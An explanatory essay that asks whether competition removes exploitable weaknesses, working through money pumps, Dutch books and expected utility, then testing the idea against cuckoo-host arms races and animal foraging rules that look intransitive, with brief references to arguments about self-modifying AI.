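# Does Competition Remove Exploitable Weaknesses? The Evolutionary and Market Arguments for Growing Rationality

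## What the claim says and what it needs to be true

Evolutionary biology, economics and artificial intelligence (AI) research each have a version of the idea that competition makes agents more rational. An agent here is anything that makes choices, such as an animal, a person, a firm or a computer program. The argument is much the same in each field. Some of the mistakes agents make follow a pattern, and predators, rivals and traders look for patterns they can profit from. Agents that keep making such a mistake lose food, offspring, money or customers, and in time the mistake disappears.

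The economic version goes back to Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), which argues that the market removes loss-making firms whatever their owners intended. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the AI version in a March 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He argued that a machine that can rewrite itself will look for its own weaknesses and remove them. He also made the general claim that "both economics and evolution act to increase the rationality of agents".

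Exploiting an agent means making it lose resources with no compensating benefit by the agent's own values. This definition, which is close to Omohundro's, depends on the agent's values. A woman who gives money to charity ends up with less, but nobody has exploited her, because she wanted the charity to have it. A weakness is a disposition that others could exploit, whether or not anyone does. An exploiter is any predator, parasite, rival, trader or attacker that gains from another's weakness.

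### Money pumps and Dutch books

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with C. An exploiter offers it B for C and a penny, then A for B and a penny, then C for A and a penny. The agent accepts each offer because it prefers what it gets to what it gives up. It ends up with C again, three pennies poorer, and the exploiter can start over. A series of trades like this, in which the agent accepts every trade but is sure to lose overall, is called a money pump.

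Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes's *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955) gives an early example. A department head offers a Mr. S. a choice of three jobs, as a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers the higher rank when the pay gap is $500 but the higher pay when the gap is $1,000, so he prefers full to associate professor, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. The department head charges him $25 for each switch to a job he prefers.

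An agent that knows all the offers in advance can escape this simple pump. It foresees that once it holds A it will pay to return to C, so it takes B and stops there. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a pump that still exploits such an agent. Suppose the agent holds A and the exploiter announces the whole plan, so the exploiter knows nothing that the agent doesn't. The agent may pay a penny now and keep A for good. If it declines, the exploiter will offer B for A, and if it declines that too, C for A. The agent reasons backwards. At the last offer it would take C, which it prefers to A. The offer before that is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. So the first choice is between paying a penny to keep A and ending up with B. The agent prefers A, even less a penny, so it pays to keep something it already owned.

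Beliefs can cost an agent money in a similar way. Someone is 60% sure that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% sure that it will not. A ticket that returns 1.00 if it rains looks worth 0.60 to her, and so does a ticket that returns 1.00 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells her both for 1.20. Exactly one ticket wins, so she gets 1.00 back and loses 0.20 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A smaller error leads to a smaller loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* uses the example of 51% for each belief, where she pays 1.02 and loses 0.02. If she were 40% sure of each, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from her for 0.80 and collect 1.00.

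Whenever betting odds break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money for anyone who accepts those odds. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that odds that obey the rules don't allow a Dutch book, at least for finite sets of bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the argument to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and notes that the statistician Bruno de Finetti called beliefs "coherent" when they don't allow a Dutch book.

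### Expected utility

Both traps catch agents who depart from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, introduces it with a coin toss that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Weighting each payoff by its chance gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4), an expected value of £3. Expected utility theory replaces the pounds with utilities, numbers that represent how much the agent values each outcome, and uses the agent's own degrees of belief as the chances:

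EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here P(s) is the agent's probability for a state of the world s, U(a, s) is the utility of what happens if the agent does a in that state, and the sum runs over all the states. An expected utility maximiser chooses as if it calculated this total for every option and picked the option with the highest. This definition leaves open how the agent actually makes its choices, so an insect could qualify without doing any arithmetic.

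The utilities come from choices between gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale, or 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

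John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit this pattern exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
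- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a gamble containing A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

Preferences that satisfy all four are coherent, in a wider sense than de Finetti's. The agent in the money pump violates transitivity. Gustafsson also constructs money pumps against agents who violate completeness or independence, but for continuity he finds only something close to one. For instance, an agent may pay a penny to avoid a one in ten chance of C, the same penny to avoid a one in a million chance, and so on for ever smaller chances. This looks odd, but the agent suffers no sure loss, because each penny buys a slightly lower risk. So even if exploiters removed every weakness that money pumps can exploit, agents could still violate continuity, and the process would end in something a little looser than full expected utility maximisation.

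### Three routes to removal

The agent's circular preferences could disappear in three ways. The agent could run out of pennies and drop out of the market, or die before it reproduces. It could notice that it has less money after every round and change its behaviour, or copy a neighbour who does better. Or a designer could rewrite its preferences.

Death and ruin change a population by selection, in which some variants become more common because they survive, grow or are copied more than others. No individual has to improve or understand anything. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) distinguish selection from learning, in which the same firms and investors stay and behave better over time. Economists have used both to defend the assumption that people in markets act rationally. The selection version, called the market selection hypothesis, is that markets move wealth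 to agents who behave rationally until only they matter. Blume and Easley conclude that it holds in some economies and fails in others.

Imitation has features of both selection and individual learning. Alchian compares imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. A firm that copies a successful rival spreads the rival's habits much as a parent passes on genes, but unlike genetic inheritance, copying is an attempt to do better.

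The routes differ most in which weaknesses they can remove. Selection and learning from experience correct a weakness only after it has caused losses. Omohundro made this point about evolution in an earlier talk, *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), saying that it "only fixes the bugs that are currently being exploited". He used this to explain why people are not fully rational. On his account, humans reason well in situations that came up often during their evolution and worse in situations that did not, because errors there went unpunished. A designer, or a machine that can redesign itself, could repair a weakness before anyone exploited it.

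### Six conditions

Pressure from exploiters can remove a weakness by any of these routes only if six conditions hold together: exposure, loss, an alternative, transmission, manageable repair and speed.

*Exposure* means that someone acts on the weakness. Bales points out that an exploiter needs to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the means. If the circular preferences concern a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can run the money pump. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a person with incoherent beliefs may never meet a clever bookmaker, and she can refuse to bet if she does. Some weaknesses waste their holder's resources even without an exploiter. Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who wastes time and fuel driving in circles. But ordinary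 life triggers only some weaknesses, whereas a determined adversary could target any of them.

The weakness must also cause its holder a *loss* large enough to matter. Losing three pennies will not ruin a rich trader. Which losses matter also depends on the route. Exploitation leaves an agent worse off by its own values, but natural selection responds only to losses that reduce survival or offspring, and market selection only to losses of wealth. An animal or an investor could therefore do badly by its own values for a very long time without either process removing the weakness responsible.

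*Alternative* means that a better variant exists. In Alchian's words, "What really counts is the various actions actually tried", because only actions that someone has tried can succeed. He compares the market to a race that the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. If every trader in a market has the same circular preferences, the pump may impoverish them all, but it cannot make a better kind of trader common until one appears.

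Then the better variant has to spread by inheritance or copying, which is called *transmission*. A shrewd trader who dies without heirs or pupils has no lasting effect on the market. Unlike genetic inheritance, copying is limited to what people can see of a successful firm, such as its usual markup or its accounting ratios, and those features may have had little to do with its success.

*Affordable repair* means that the repair costs less than the loss it prevents. If p is the chance that someone exploits the weakness, L the loss when they do and c the cost of repair, then repair pays when

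p × L > c

Suppose the agent has a one in ten chance of ever meeting an exploiter, who would take three pennies. The expected loss is 0.3 pennies, so a repair that costs a penny isn't worthwhile. If the exploiter would keep pumping until he had taken a hundred pennies, the expected loss is ten pennies and the same repair is worthwhile. Selection can favor the repair without anyone calculating this. In that case, L and c are measured in offspring or capital, and a protected variant outgrows an unprotected one when pL > c.

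Several things can raise c. Bales lists the effort that could have gone into something more useful, and the computation needed to choose consistently when an agent describes the world in fine detail. A third factor is that an agent may object to what its successor would do. To build a successor without circular preferences, an agent that has them must drop one, say its preference for C over A. The successor will then pay to have A instead of C, which the original agent, still preferring C, regards as worse than useless. Even Omohundro predicts that machines will remove their irrationalities only if doing so is "not too expensive".

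Company boards may have a weakness that is not worth fixing. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each ranking is transitive, but majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A board that votes by majority can therefore have the same preferences as the agent in the money pump. Boards in fiercely competitive industries still vote this way, and Bales infers that the weakness does them little harm or that majority voting has benefits that outweigh it. The example shows that majority voting can survive competition, but it does not settle which of his two explanations is right.

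*Speed* means that repair spreads faster than exploiters adapt. When each side's improvement pushes the other to improve, the two are in an arms race, and a defence that takes ten generations to spread does little good if exploiters find a way round it in five. Trial-and-error learning has a similar problem, because it requires an agent to compare the results of different actions, and Alchian argued that a changing environment makes that comparison impossible.

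### Gone, unused or changed

An agent may stop losing pennies to the money pump because it no longer has the weakness. For example, it may now prefer A to C and so refuse the third trade. But it may also stop losing them while still preferring C to A, because the exploiter has moved away or the agent no longer trades with strangers. The losses will then resume if the exploiter comes back or the agent has to trade with strangers again.

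The weakness may instead have changed form. The agent's preferences are now fully coherent, so the exploiter sells it a worthless A under a false description. Bales emphasizes this possibility because people who take advantage of others seldom use money pumps. Fraudsters lie, investors profit from knowing more about the stock market, and employers and states rely on economic power or threats. Coherent preferences don't protect against any of these. Once the pump is closed, an exploiter can often switch to another method, and the repair rule has to allow for that. If half of all exploiters would switch to a trick that costs the agent just as much, closing the pump prevents only half the expected loss, which is five pennies instead of ten in the earlier example.

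Losses to the old trick stop in all of these cases, so a record of those losses is not enough to distinguish them. Offering the agent the old trades again shows whether the weakness is gone or merely unused. Detecting a weakness that has changed form requires counting all of the agent's losses to exploiters, whatever trick they use.

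## Cuckoos and the birds that raise their young

Some birds never raise their own young. They lay their eggs in the nests of other species, called hosts, which incubate the eggs and feed the chicks. This behavior, called brood parasitism, has evolved separately in seven groups of birds. It is a good first test of the argument because researchers can easily count the chicks a host loses. They can also check whether a host has the weakness, accepting foreign eggs, by putting a fake egg in its nest.

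Most of the evidence concerns the common cuckoo, which breeds across Europe and Asia. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) reports that a female lays about eight eggs a season. She visits a nest in the late afternoon while the host is still laying, removes one of the host's eggs, lays her own in its place and is gone in under ten seconds. Her egg hatches first. When the chick is a few hours old, still naked and blind, it pushes everything else out of the nest. The hosts feed it for about five weeks, while it grows to six times their weight, and they raise no young of their own from that nest. Cowbirds, brood parasites of the Americas, can do their hosts less harm, because some of the host's chicks may survive alongside the cowbird chick.

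### The contest over eggs

A host can throw out an egg that looks wrong, or abandon the nest and start again. Birds that cuckoos cannot use, because they nest in holes or feed their chicks on seeds, rarely reject odd eggs. Davies takes this as evidence that hosts evolved egg rejection in response to cuckoos.

Rejection in turn changed the cuckoos. The common cuckoo consists of several strains, each of which favours one host species and lays eggs that resemble that host's to some degree. Most European hosts reject eggs unlike their own, and their cuckoos lay eggs that match reasonably well. Dunnocks accept any egg, and the cuckoos that use them lay a pale brown, spotted egg among the plain blue ones. Cuckoos also lay in a way that makes rejection less likely. They visit the nest very briefly, in the afternoon, while the host is laying. When Davies and his colleague Michael Brooke put model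 eggs in the nests of reed warblers, the birds were more likely to reject an egg if it appeared at dawn, if it appeared before they had begun to lay, or if they had seen a stuffed cuckoo on the nest.

Hosts can respond to good mimicry by evolving eggs that are harder to copy. If each female lays a uniform clutch but females differ from one another, a cuckoo egg that matches one clutch stands out in the next. Daurian redstarts in north-eastern China lay either blue or pink eggs, while the local cuckoos lay pale blue ones. Zhang, Santema and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evidence that cuckoos choose host nests following an egg matching strategy*, found cuckoo eggs in 19.3% of blue clutches and 7.9% of pink ones. To test whether cuckoos chose between them, they set up two dummy nests, one of each colour, beside each of 134 active nests. Cuckoos laid in 22 of these groups and picked a blue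 clutch in 20 of them. Pink eggs protect the females that lay them, but because cuckoos choose which nests to lay in, females that lay blue eggs bear most of the losses.

Individual hosts also become stricter with experience. Grey bushchats in south-western China usually accept a blue model egg. *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that they rejected it at only 1 of 18 nests. At 11 other nests, the birds had just thrown out a white finch egg, and at 6 of these they then rejected the blue model too. This second group received the blue egg later in incubation and had more time to learn what their own eggs looked like, which may explain part of the difference.

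In *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, Xu, Servedio and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of learning with a mathematical model of cowbirds and a single host. The more the hosts learned from rejecting an egg, the stricter their inherited standards became and the closer the parasite's eggs came to matching the hosts' own. Learning therefore promoted evolution in the model, even though birds that can learn have less need of inherited skill.

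The contest has also spread to other stages of nesting. Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Nest desertion as an anti-parasitism strategy in hosts*, followed 1,116 grey bushchat nests over five seasons. When a cuckoo laid in a nest with one or two eggs, the bushchats deserted 14 times out of 16. With four or five eggs, they deserted only 8 times out of 50, presumably because they had more to lose by starting again. Cuckoos in this area mostly lay late (50 nests against 16), whereas cuckoos that use reed warblers prefer nests at an early stage. Zhong and colleagues suggest that desertion favoured late-laying cuckoos, though they cannot tell from their data which habit came first.

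Some hosts attack cuckoos before they can lay, which is risky because the noise reveals the nest. Researchers in Hungary compared cuckoo activity at 51 great reed warbler nests during two quiet minutes and two minutes of mobbing, and report in *Host alarm calls attract the unwanted attention* that the alarm calls attract cuckoos.

### How often hosts reject foreign eggs

Researchers usually measure rejection by adding a model egg to a nest and checking it for about six days. They count a rejection if the egg disappears or the birds desert the nest, and an acceptance if the birds are still incubating the egg. Xu and colleagues report that hosts reject 60–100% of foreign eggs where cuckoo eggs best match their own, and 0–40% where the match is poor. Many hosts of the brown-headed cowbird, whose eggs generally do not match theirs, reject fewer than 30%, but American robins reject more than 90%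 of cowbird eggs.

These rates depend heavily on which egg the researcher uses. In *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, Yan, Wang and Liang (2025) studied one of the most heavily parasitized species on record, with cuckoo eggs in 34–66% of nests in northern China. The warblers rejected 87–100% of plain white budgerigar eggs, depending on the stage of laying, and 67–83% of budgerigar eggs with painted black spots. They accepted all 30 eggs from other Oriental reed warblers. Generations of parasitism have made these birds very good at detecting eggs that look clearly different from their own, but they would still accept a cuckoo egg that matched perfectly.

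### Too little time, or too high a price?

Many host species accept eggs that look clearly different from their own. Davies compared experiments on 58 cuckoo host species and 51 cowbird host species, and called a species an acceptor if it rejected fewer than a quarter of the non-matching eggs. By this measure, 26% of the cuckoo hosts and 53% of the cowbird hosts were acceptors.

One explanation is evolutionary lag. Rejection would benefit the hosts, but either no bird in the population has the genes for it or those genes have not had time to spread. Davies finds Hosoi and Rothstein's work on cowbirds perhaps the most convincing evidence. Cowbirds have spread through North America over the past two hundred years as people cleared the forests, and they have met many new hosts. Hosoi and Rothstein compared these forest species with grassland and scrub species that have lived with cowbirds for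 much longer. The old hosts rejected more, and among them the species that lose most to cowbirds rejected most. Among the new hosts, rejection had no relation to losses. Selection seems to have had time to match defences to losses only in the old hosts.

The other explanation is equilibrium, in which hosts accept because rejection costs more than it saves. Suppose a host loses 3 chicks if a cuckoo lays in its nest and it accepts the egg. A host that rejects odd eggs saves those 3 chicks, but it sometimes makes mistakes, and in 10% of clean nests it throws out one egg of its own. If cuckoos lay in a share q of nests, rejection pays when

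3 × q > 0.1 × (1 − q)

The repair rule applies here, measured in chicks. At 5% parasitism, rejection saves an average of 0.15 chicks per nest and loses 0.095, so the host does better to reject. At 2%, it saves only 0.06 and loses 0.098, so the host does better to accept every egg. The savings and losses are equal at about 3.2% parasitism.

Davies and his colleagues did a similar calculation for reed warblers. An accepting pair keeps all 4 eggs in a clean nest and none in a parasitised one. A rejecting pair that faces a well-matched cuckoo egg picks the wrong egg 30% of the time and raises nothing. The other 70% of the time, it removes the cuckoo egg but breaks an average of half an egg of its own, leaving 2.5 of its remaining 3. It therefore keeps an average of 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 eggs in a parasitised nest. In a clean nest, mistakes reduce its average to 3.6 eggs. Rejecting is therefore better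 than accepting only if cuckoos use more than 19% of nests. Cuckoos used 22% of nests at the study site in 1985, 9% the year after and 6% across Britain. The warblers accepted 97% of well-matched model eggs.

So the warblers' behaviour was close to the best policy under the calculation, but the threshold depends on the assumption that they make mistakes as often in clean nests as in parasitised ones. If they made mistakes in only 10% of clean nests, the threshold would drop to about 6%, and the two policies would work about equally well for the average British reed warbler.

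The equilibrium can also maintain itself. In a model by Takasu and colleagues that Davies describes, cuckoos raise fewer young as hosts that reject their eggs become more common, and cuckoo numbers fall. Parasitism can then become too rare for rejection to give hosts a net benefit, so the defence stops spreading while many hosts still accept the eggs.

Rejecting a foreign egg also harms some hosts more than others. Cowbird eggs have thick shells, and small-billed birds that cannot remove them must either accept the egg or desert the nest. Experiments on magpies in Spain support the idea that great spotted cuckoos destroy the broods of magpies that reject cuckoo eggs, which can make acceptance the better choice for a magpie that would still raise some of its own young. In South Africa, Jacobin cuckoos lay plain white eggs among the spotted eggs of bulbuls, and the bulbuls keep them. National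 Geographic's *Staying out of the arms race, or when evolution goes "meh"* describes work by the biologist Oliver Krüger, who concluded that one of these species, the Cape bulbul, would lose more than it gained by fighting back.

Davies expects nature to contain cases of both lag and equilibrium, and the evidence supports this. Lag fits the cowbird's new hosts well, while equilibrium fits reed warblers that accept eggs very like their own. The dunnock remains a puzzle because it suffers about as much parasitism as hosts that have evolved rejection, and it should easily tell the cuckoo's brown spotted egg from its own blue one.

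### Why hosts feed cuckoo chicks

Hosts that inspect their eggs closely will still feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own young. How much they feed it depends partly on its begging call. Davies and his colleagues put single blackbird or song thrush chicks, as heavy as a cuckoo chick, in reed warbler nests and found that the warblers fed them less than they would a cuckoo. When a loudspeaker beside the nest played the cuckoo's rapid begging call, which sounds like a whole brood of warblers, the warblers fed the substitute chick as much as they would a cuckoo.

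In *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts* (1993), Arnon Lotem proposed an explanation for why hosts don't learn to recognise cuckoo chicks. A host memorises the eggs in its first nest and later rejects any that look different. If a cuckoo has laid in that first nest, the host learns both kinds of egg, so it accepts such cuckoo eggs in future but still recognises its own. If it learned chicks the same way, it would learn only the cuckoo chick, which is alone in the nest by then, and would reject its own chicks for the rest of its life.

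A small example shows why such learning cannot benefit the host overall. Suppose a bird breeds twice and each nest has a 10% chance of a cuckoo. The chance that it learns to recognize a cuckoo chick as its own in the first nest and then rejects its real brood in the second is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. The chance that it learns correctly and then rejects a cuckoo chick in the second nest is 0.9 × 0.1, also 9%. The two outcomes are equally likely at any level of parasitism, so learning benefits the bird only if rejecting a cuckoo chick is worth more than a whole brood. It is worth much less, because the host's own eggs are already gone and rejection saves only the effort of feeding the cuckoo and perhaps the time for another attempt.

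Lotem's model also explains why chick rejection occurs mostly in species whose young grow up beside the parasite. A bird that learns from a mixed brood still accepts its own chicks. Other explanations remain possible. For example, cuckoo chicks may be too rare in most populations to select for any defence. Lotem's argument applies only to recognition learned from the first brood, and some hosts have evolved a way to reject cuckoo chicks. But the argument shows that a large, visible and repeated loss can persist when the available remedy is worse.

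### Which side evolves faster

Cuckoos may also stay ahead of their hosts because they are under stronger selection. Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, argued that a lineage under strong selection can out-evolve one under weak selection. They called this the life-dinner principle, because a predator runs for its dinner while its prey runs for its life. They used brood parasites and their hosts as an example of such an unequal contest.

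The inequality becomes clear only over many generations. In a single encounter, the host has more to lose, since a female cuckoo whose egg is rejected loses one of about eight, while a host that accepts the egg loses a whole brood. But every cuckoo alive hatched from an egg that a host accepted, and so did all its ancestors. Most British reed warbler nests never contain a cuckoo egg, so a warbler that accepts any egg will usually breed normally and pass the habit on.

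McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, tested the principle with mathematical models and found that it holds only when other things are equal. Prey usually outnumber their predators, so each individual seldom meets one, and selection on the prey can be weak even though every capture is fatal. This rare-enemy principle works against the first principle, which predicts stronger selection on prey. The models do not cover brood parasites, but by the same reasoning both principles favor the cuckoo, because it depends entirely on fooling hosts and is much rarer than they are.

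### When cuckoos become rare

Where cuckoos stay common, their hosts may hardly change. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Brood parasitism and egg recognition in three bunting hosts of the cuckoos*, cite studies of great reed warblers in which neither the parasitism rate nor the rejection of cuckoo eggs changed much over 70 years. But at Wicken Fen in eastern England, most of the cuckoos have disappeared. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, report that parasitism of reed warbler nests there fell from 24% in 1985 to 1% in 2012. The warblers' defences declined over the same period, so better defences did not drive the cuckoos out. Food shortages or poor conditions on migration are likelier causes.

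The share of warbler pairs that mobbed a model cuckoo fell from 90% to 38%. They mobbed jays and sparrowhawks as often as before, so they had not simply become less aggressive. Pairs rejected non-matching model eggs at 31 of 42 nests in 1985–86, 32 of 126 in 1997 and 11 of 59 in 2012, a drop from 74% to 19%. (The paper's abstract gives the drop as 61% to 11%.)

Most of this change was probably behavioural rather than genetic. The early decline was too fast for a genetic model to explain, and warblers' behaviour varies as much with local risk in a single season as the population's did over three decades. So the birds became exploitable again without losing the capacity to defend themselves.

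That capacity could bring the defences back quickly. *Social transmission of a host defense against cuckoo parasitism* (Davies and Welbergen, 2009) found that reed warblers mobbed cuckoos more on their own territory after watching neighbours mob a cuckoo. Watching neighbours mob a harmless parrot had no effect. However, recovery would need some birds that still recognise the danger. In the 1980s, placing a model cuckoo at the nest raised the rejection of well-matched eggs from 1 in 25 to 9 in 23, but in 2012 warblers that had seen the model rejected only 1 in 14. The 2012 sample is small, but Thorogood and Davies suggest that more warblers now have no experience of cuckoos.

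Other hosts keep their defences even where cuckoos rarely parasitise them. In the bunting study, Zhang and colleagues searched for nests of three bunting species in south-western China and found one parasitised nest of each, out of 115, 222 and 25. When they added blue or red model eggs, the buntings rejected 77–100% of them, depending on the species and the colour. The buntings may have faced many more cuckoos in the past, or they may reject foreign eggs for another reason, such as keeping the nest clear of objects that attract predators. Defences can outlast the danger. The red-billed leiothrix, a cuckoo host that people took to Hawaii 150 years ago, still rejects foreign eggs strongly.

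The harm done by rejecting eggs could explain why reed warblers lower their guard when cuckoos are scarce and buntings don't. A reed warbler that rejects eggs risks destroying its own, so it gains by rejecting less when there are few cuckoos. If a bunting threw out one of its own eggs in only 1% of clean nests, with the other figures as in the earlier example, rejection would be beneficial whenever parasitism exceeded about 0.33%. The rates in the three species were 0.45%, 0.87% and 4%, though each is based on a single parasitised nest. Zhang and colleagues did not report how often buntings throw out their own eggs, so we can't tell whether the defence is still beneficial or merely does too little harm for selection to remove it.

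## Animals whose fittest choices break the rules of rational choice

Several philosophers have claimed that natural selection makes animals reason well in general. W. V. Quine wrote in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that creatures that persistently draw wrong conclusions from experience tend to die before they reproduce. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, quotes Jerry Fodor's view that selection "guarantees that organisms either know the elements of logic or become posthumous". Stich also reconstructs an argument that Daniel Dennett had only hinted at. True beliefs help an animal cope with its surroundings, so selection favours ways of reasoning that mostly lead to true beliefs, and those ways of reasoning are rational. On this view, psychologists who find that people reason badly must have misread their experiments.

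Stich replied that selection need not produce the best possible design, and that the fittest design need not be the most rational one. He argued the first point in a later book, *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). Chance can eliminate a useful gene, and selection can only spread variants that already exist. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues add in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* that many departures from the best choice have almost no effect on an animal's fitness, so selection does little to remove them.

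For the second point, Stich used experiments by the psychologist John Garcia. Garcia's group gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour, then enough radiation to make them ill. After one episode, the rats avoided the flavour. Other laboratories got the same result when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. The rats did not learn to avoid the cage they had eaten in, or food pellets of an unusual size. They behaved as if they believed, falsely, that the flavour caused the illness. Stich suspects that the belief is usually false in the wild too, because most of the diseases rats catch probably don't come from distinctively flavoured food. He had no data on this, but he argued that such a finding would not puzzle a biologist, because a rat loses little by giving up a harmless food and may die if it eats the same poison twice.

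A way of reasoning that usually works can also fail badly outside the setting where it evolved. Stich describes a toad that learns in one trial to avoid a noxious millipede but keeps swallowing lead pellets rolled past it until it is full. In the wild, the toad's rule that "small moving things that don't taste bad are food" is nearly always right. *Rationality, Reliability, and Natural Selection* (Feldman, 1988) argues that some of Stich's criticisms depend on doubtful readings of psychological experiments, but it raises two other objections to the evolutionary argument.

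Stich points out that defining rational reasoning as whatever selection favours would rescue the argument only by making its conclusion true by definition. He adds that the psychologists were testing whether people follow logic, probability theory and decision theory, which this definition doesn't address.

### False alarms

Garcia's rats are an example of a general trade-off between two kinds of error. Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. If it stays and the rustle is a snake, it loses 100 units of fitness, which is its success in leaving descendants. If it flees from nothing, it loses 1 unit. With p as the chance of a snake, fleeing pays when

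100 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which means whenever p is greater than 1 in 101. If snakes cause one rustle in 50, an animal that always flees loses an average of 0.98 units per rustle, and one that always stays loses 2. Fleeing is the better policy even though 49 of every 50 alarms are false.

It is harder to say whether an animal that runs from every rustle has false beliefs. It would behave the same way whether it believed each time that there was a snake, which is nearly always wrong, or accurately believed that there was a 2% chance of a snake and weighed the consequences to maximise expected utility. The philosophers Roche and Sober show that organisms that take risks in forming beliefs can be fitter than those that take none, and they ask how an observer should choose between interpreting an animal's beliefs as sometimes false and interpreting them as always true.

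Changing the stakes would help tell them apart. Suppose the animal is on a rich patch of food, so it loses 3 units if it flees when there is no snake. An animal that puts the chance of a snake at 2% should now stay, because fleeing saves 2 units on average but wastes 2.94, while an animal that is certain of the snake will still run.

Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, distinguish biases in how an animal sees the world from biases in what it does. They argue that a distorted view can be optimal, whereas biased behaviour is by definition suboptimal. Only behaviour matters for exploitation, and even the best policy can be exploited. A rival could rustle the grass and take the food that the animal leaves behind. If the rival faked one rustle for every natural one, 1 rustle in 100 would still be a snake, and the animal would still do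 better to flee from them all, even though it would lose food to every fake. Unless it could learn to tell the fakes apart, it could stop the thefts only by ignoring rustles, which would harm it more than the thefts do.

### Food that may not be there later

The snake example breaks none of the axioms of expected utility theory, but some good foraging rules appear to break one of them, transitivity. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, modelled an animal that maximises its long-run rate of food intake. They showed that for some combinations of foods A, B and C, the animal should choose B over A, C over B, and A over C when offered two at a time.

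The result needs two assumptions, set out in the University of Bristol paper *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*. The options available now must help predict those available soon, and at least one food must take a different amount of time to handle from the others. An example with invented numbers, much simpler than the model, shows how these assumptions produce circular preferences.

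| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Minutes before it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Elsewhere, the animal gathers an average of 0.5 units a minute. When it finds A and B together, it should take B, which gives 4 units in four minutes. If it eats A instead, B is gone before it finishes, and it gets 2 units plus 1 from two minutes of foraging elsewhere. When it finds B and C, it should take C, which gives 6 units in the same four minutes, because whichever one it leaves will disappear. When it finds A and C, it should start with A, because C will still be there two minutes later when it has finished A. Eating both gives it 8 units in six minutes. If it starts with C, it loses A and gets 6 units plus 1 from two minutes elsewhere.

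In McNamara and colleagues' model, foods appear and disappear by chance, so the animal may also benefit from skipping a poor item because a better one could soon return.

A trader could not easily pump this animal, although its circular choices look like the preferences behind a money pump. In a money pump, the agent gives up one thing to get another. The forager takes A before C because it expects to have both. If a trader offered it A in exchange for C, it would get 3 units over the next four minutes by accepting and 6 by refusing, so it would do better to refuse. The economist Herbert Gintis made a similar point in Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014). He found nothing anomalous in the result, because eating A while C waits is a different option from eating A while B disappears, which means there are more than three options.

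Fawcett and colleagues, who include all three researchers who built the 2014 model, note that the axioms apply to one-off choices. Choosing a complete rule for what to do in every situation is also a one-off choice. The forager's rule brings in more food than any other, so choosing it over the other rules is coherent.

Real animals may follow such a rule without understanding it, and that could make them exploitable. If a rival always took C while the animal was eating A, the animal would get 3 units in four minutes instead of 6. But the rule is a weakness only while such rivals are rare or new. If rivals did this often, C would no longer last three minutes on average, and selection would favour eating C first.

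An option can also affect an animal's choice by serving as insurance. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) showed in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* that this too can make intransitive choices the fittest. As Fawcett and colleagues explain, a well-fed animal should feed where it is safe, and a starving one should go where there is most food, even if predators hunt there. For an animal in between, the best choice depends on what it could fall back on. If a rich but dangerous patch is nearby and likely to stay, the animal can feed safely now and use that patch in an emergency. Without it, the animal may have to take more risks now to build up its reserves.

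The dangerous patch therefore changes which of two other feeding places the animal chooses, even while the animal avoids the patch. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a less attractive third option should not change which of two options an agent prefers.

All of these results require present options to predict future ones. An earlier model seemed to show that context-dependent choice could outcompete rational choice without this link. Fawcett and colleagues object that the model considered only a restricted set of rules, none of which let the animal respond to its own energy reserves. The set therefore excluded the best rule, and context-dependent choice had outcompeted only inferior ones.

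### Risks that a whole lineage shares

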